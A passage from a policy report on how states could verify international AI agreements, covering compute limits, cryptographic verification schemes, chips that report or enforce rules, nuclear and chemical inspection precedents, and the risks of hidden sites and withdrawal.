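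At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a group of 128 chips would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 780 such groups, and developers are learning to train over slow connections, so the limit would need regular revision. The limit would also prevent the data centre from doing large training runs that the agreement allowed.

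AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors go beyond checking hardware, working alongside laboratory and data-centre staff and questioning them about their projects. Inspectors could also direct a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records for possible violations. Anyone hiding a training run would then have to keep it from colleagues and leave no trace in the records the agents search.

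This is the strongest argument for acting before better chips exist, but it relies on very broad access and a modest standard for readiness. Inspectors can count chips now, but Ansari cites a study in which Brundage and colleagues judge the most demanding audits not yet feasible. Those audits would combine short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. MIRI's researchers themselves expect most of the technical methods they reviewed to need years of development.

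#### The Oxford Martin scheme

Harack and colleagues, in a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a way to check computation without giving inspectors the underlying secrets. It uses cryptographic commitments, which, like the hashes of network traffic, fix a piece of data without revealing it. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Both states inspect the hardware in the declared data centres and monitor it continuously afterwards.
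2. As the chips work, trusted equipment produces commitments to the code, data and model weights they use.
3. The state under inspection later sends the encrypted material to a neutral data centre that both states have built and verified. Computers there confirm that it matches the commitments.
4. The verifier's secret tests run on the material inside the neutral data centre, and only the results leave.

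The commitments could come from the confidential-computing features in existing AI chips or from new, narrow-purpose devices on the network. Harack and colleagues suggest using both, so that the agreement would not depend on trusting either one alone. They think the network devices might take only several months of focused work to build and install. The devices don't need the most advanced circuits, so the two states could make them together in an older factory. By contrast, neither state can examine the whole structure of a finished AI chip without destroying it.

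The scheme as a whole would take longer. Harack and colleagues estimate that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. The table shows how they judge several kinds of agreement. Under the agreements to share knowledge and chips, the supplying state would have to tolerate some risk of misuse.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
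|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

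Their estimate allows for difficult conditions. They assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve rapidly, and that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. But they also assume that governments want the scheme to succeed, and acknowledge many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of installing the network devices at scale.

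The neutral data centre may be the hardest part for both states to accept. It would receive some of their most valuable secrets, and the host state might seize the equipment or shut the centre down in a crisis. For this reason, Harack and colleagues list its location among the main political choices. A site in a third country would avoid giving either rival physical control, but both would then have to trust that country.

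Rivals have built verification methods together before. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks that governments should weigh.

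The comparable work for AI is still small. Amodo describes its pilot system, which records network traffic and reruns work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers for a test in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make the results more useful than a developer's own demonstration.

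#### Chips that report or chips that enforce

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of agreement that FlexHEG, the proposed second processor in a sealed enclosure, could support. In a verification-based agreement, the chips produce trustworthy reports and governments decide how to respond to a violation. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce rules that the governments have approved.

Built-in rules need a procedure for changing them. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring consensus among a group of approvers, or a large majority of member states. Each update could expire after a set time, and baseline rules would apply if governments could not agree. A simple model in their study suggests that agreements of both kinds could be stable under reasonable assumptions, though it treats every action and outcome as all-or-nothing.

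Both states would first have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in ways that outsiders could not easily spot. They therefore suggest that the states design the system together and justify every choice. Alternatively, each state could build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, giving each state a strong reason to make the enclosures it builds hard to defeat.

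A reporting agreement requires less of each government, but its protection ends when a state stops reporting. Rules built into chips might keep working after that state withdrew, at least until its engineers defeated them. The governments most likely to want such rules on a rival's chips are also likely to resist them on their own.

#### How much proof is worth the secrets it reveals?

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Inspectors would sometimes have to visit a site because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, and how much spying it would risk in return, rather than the results of a technical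 calculation.

The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on the complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which required the most intrusive checks.

Here too, the number of visits would matter little without other evidence. If one of a country's 100 declared data centres were breaking the rules, inspecting three at random would have a 3% chance of including it, and inspecting seven a 7% chance. Power readings or staff reports that directed inspectors to the right site would help more than four extra random visits.

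Evidence of compliance can also expose what a state wants to hide. Daley draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access needed to prove compliance may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A verifier's log of training runs, for example, could show how quickly a rival was advancing. The inspector might report to an intelligence agency as well as to the treaty body.

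Better analysis does not remove the conflict between detecting cheating and protecting secrets, and it can make the next political dispute harder. Daley argues that AI can extract more evidence of cheating from the same records, but also more secrets. If states respond by releasing less data, more uncertainty remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can demand stronger proof.

To reduce the exposure, Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment and rely on automated checks, with human inspectors only for ambiguous cases. Harack and colleagues also want research on data centres in containers, which states could verify before moving them to undisclosed military locations. States could also delay verification until the information is less sensitive. But if a forbidden run takes 90 days and the records arrive 60 days late, the verifier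 has at most 30 days to stop it.

#### What the other controls add

Know-your-customer records would help inspectors identify who was using a declared data centre. Each government would normally collect these records from its own companies, so the other government would have to trust the records or audit the providers. Ansari cites a proposal to copy the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. This approach would not require a formal treaty, but it would not cover state-owned data centres with no outside customers.

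Watermarks would do almost nothing to help enforce a limit on training. Weight security would matter more, because a state could get around the limit by stealing another state's model weights. Weight security could also make it easier to monitor how a state uses its models, since inspectors would know which machines to watch if the weights never left a few data centres. But inspectors would then need access to the data centres that held the most valuable files.

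#### If one side withdraws

Withdrawal would end the inspections but leave the chips in place. Suppose each state owned a million H100-equivalents and had agreed to keep every training run below 10^26 FLOP. If one withdrew and could use all its chips together at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, it would reach the limit in about three days and 10^27 FLOP in about a month. Having to connect many data centres would slow the work, but the state could prepare the connections before announcing its withdrawal.

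The other state would still have an accurate recent inventory of the chips and their locations. It would know how large the danger was, but might have little time to respond. Limiting the number of chips would give it more time, since a state with only 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to complete the same 10^26-FLOP run.

### Many states accept a low limit or a halt

Small hidden sites would be a serious problem under a treaty that set a low limit on training, and under one that halted training, any undeclared run could be a violation. Satellites can miss small sites, so the verifier would depend mainly on an inventory of chips and on people who reported violations.

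Aarne and Petrie describe an international body that could maintain the inventory. It would register chip factories, AI chips and data centres, oversee production, and track older chips that lacked the new controls. National intelligence agencies would search for violations and probably report them to the body, much as they do for nuclear weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that concentrating compute in fewer countries would reduce the number of governments that had to take part, though countries without chips may see that as a reason to stay out.

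#### What a hidden site could do

Aarne and Petrie accept that some small sites would escape the inventory, because the most powerful models need far more computing power than those sites would have. Their argument is reasonable for a limit on frontier training but weaker for a halt, especially if someone has already copied a frontier model.

Ansari reports that fine-tuning (training an existing model further) typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the model's original training. For a model that took 10^26 FLOP, that would be less than 10^24. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could do 10^24 operations in about 29 days while drawing only about a megawatt. A strict halt would probably forbid fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning would not make every old model much more dangerous.

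Weight security would have to begin before the halt, and it could not cover models whose weights developers had already published. Watermarks would not reveal a hidden model, because the violator could leave them out.

Customer records might become easier to interpret under a halt. A company that rented tens of thousands of chips could no longer say they were for an ordinary training run, though it might still claim to be serving customers. The records would not cover providers in countries outside the treaty or states that used their own data centres.

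#### Borrowing from nuclear and chemical inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines accounts of declared nuclear material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Its inspectors also seal equipment and containers so they can see on a later visit whether anyone has opened them. An AI inspectorate could do the same, with a chip registry instead of material accounts and seals on servers between visits.

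China already admits IAEA inspectors, who work alongside two Chinese nuclear agencies. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests this as a possible precedent for AI because it shows that technical inspection can work without fully independent national regulators. Ansari also points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts chemicals by risk and allows challenge inspections of suspected violations. Many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses, so this comparison may fit chips better than the nuclear one in some respects.

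AI chips differ from nuclear material in ways that make them harder to inspect. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border detectors can sometimes find it, but an AI chip looks much like other electronics. The same chip can also help design a medicine and then train a forbidden model. Training produces a file that someone can copy and move elsewhere, so an inspector who arrives later may find an ordinary server doing lawful work.

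Daley adds that some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's weapons. A state that expected advanced AI to bring it a lasting monopoly might see no comparable reason for restraint. The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build and still has gaps. Ansari nevertheless cites Mauricio Baker's conclusion that, with preparation, verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control.

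#### Hiding and leaving

A state that hides chips keeps the benefits of membership and gives no warning. Other members would have to detect the violation through a gap in the inventory, an insider's report or intelligence. If one government offered secret evidence, others might suspect that it was protecting its sources, exaggerating or pursuing a rival. Smaller states would have to trust either that government or an international body that depended on its information.

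If a state withdrew openly, the other members would at least know that it was no longer bound. They would keep the last inventory and could watch large sites from space. They could also stop selling the state chips, though this would have little effect if it made its own. Chips with built-in rules might block forbidden work for a time, or stop working when their licences expired. Chips that only reported their use would provide no further evidence once the state cut off the reports. The state would also keep every model it already had.

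The table compares the evidence and risks in the three scenarios.

| | One state polices exports | The US and China admit inspectors | Many states accept a low limit or a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Some missing chips become visible, but not their use | Inspectors can count them now; secure reports on use need more work | Good evidence on registered chips, none on hidden ones |
| Outside sensors | Mostly satellite images | Power and network readings at declared sites | Useful at declared sites; small hidden sites escape |
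| KYC rules | Cover providers under the exporter's influence | Help identify customers if inspectors can audit the records | Large rentals stand out; state-owned sites and non-members escape |
| Watermarks | No evidence about chips or training | Almost no evidence about training | No evidence about an unmarked hidden model |
| Weight security | Protects the exporter's models without foreign consent | Reduces theft but cannot rule out earlier copies | Essential before a halt; cannot recall published models |
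| Trust needed | Resellers, cloud providers and countries in between | Inspectors, shared equipment and any neutral data centre | An international body and the states that supply its intelligence |
| After withdrawal | The rival never joined; it keeps its chips and can replace imports | Chips, models and a recent inventory remain, with little warning time | Models and an ageing inventory remain; built-in rules may cause delay |
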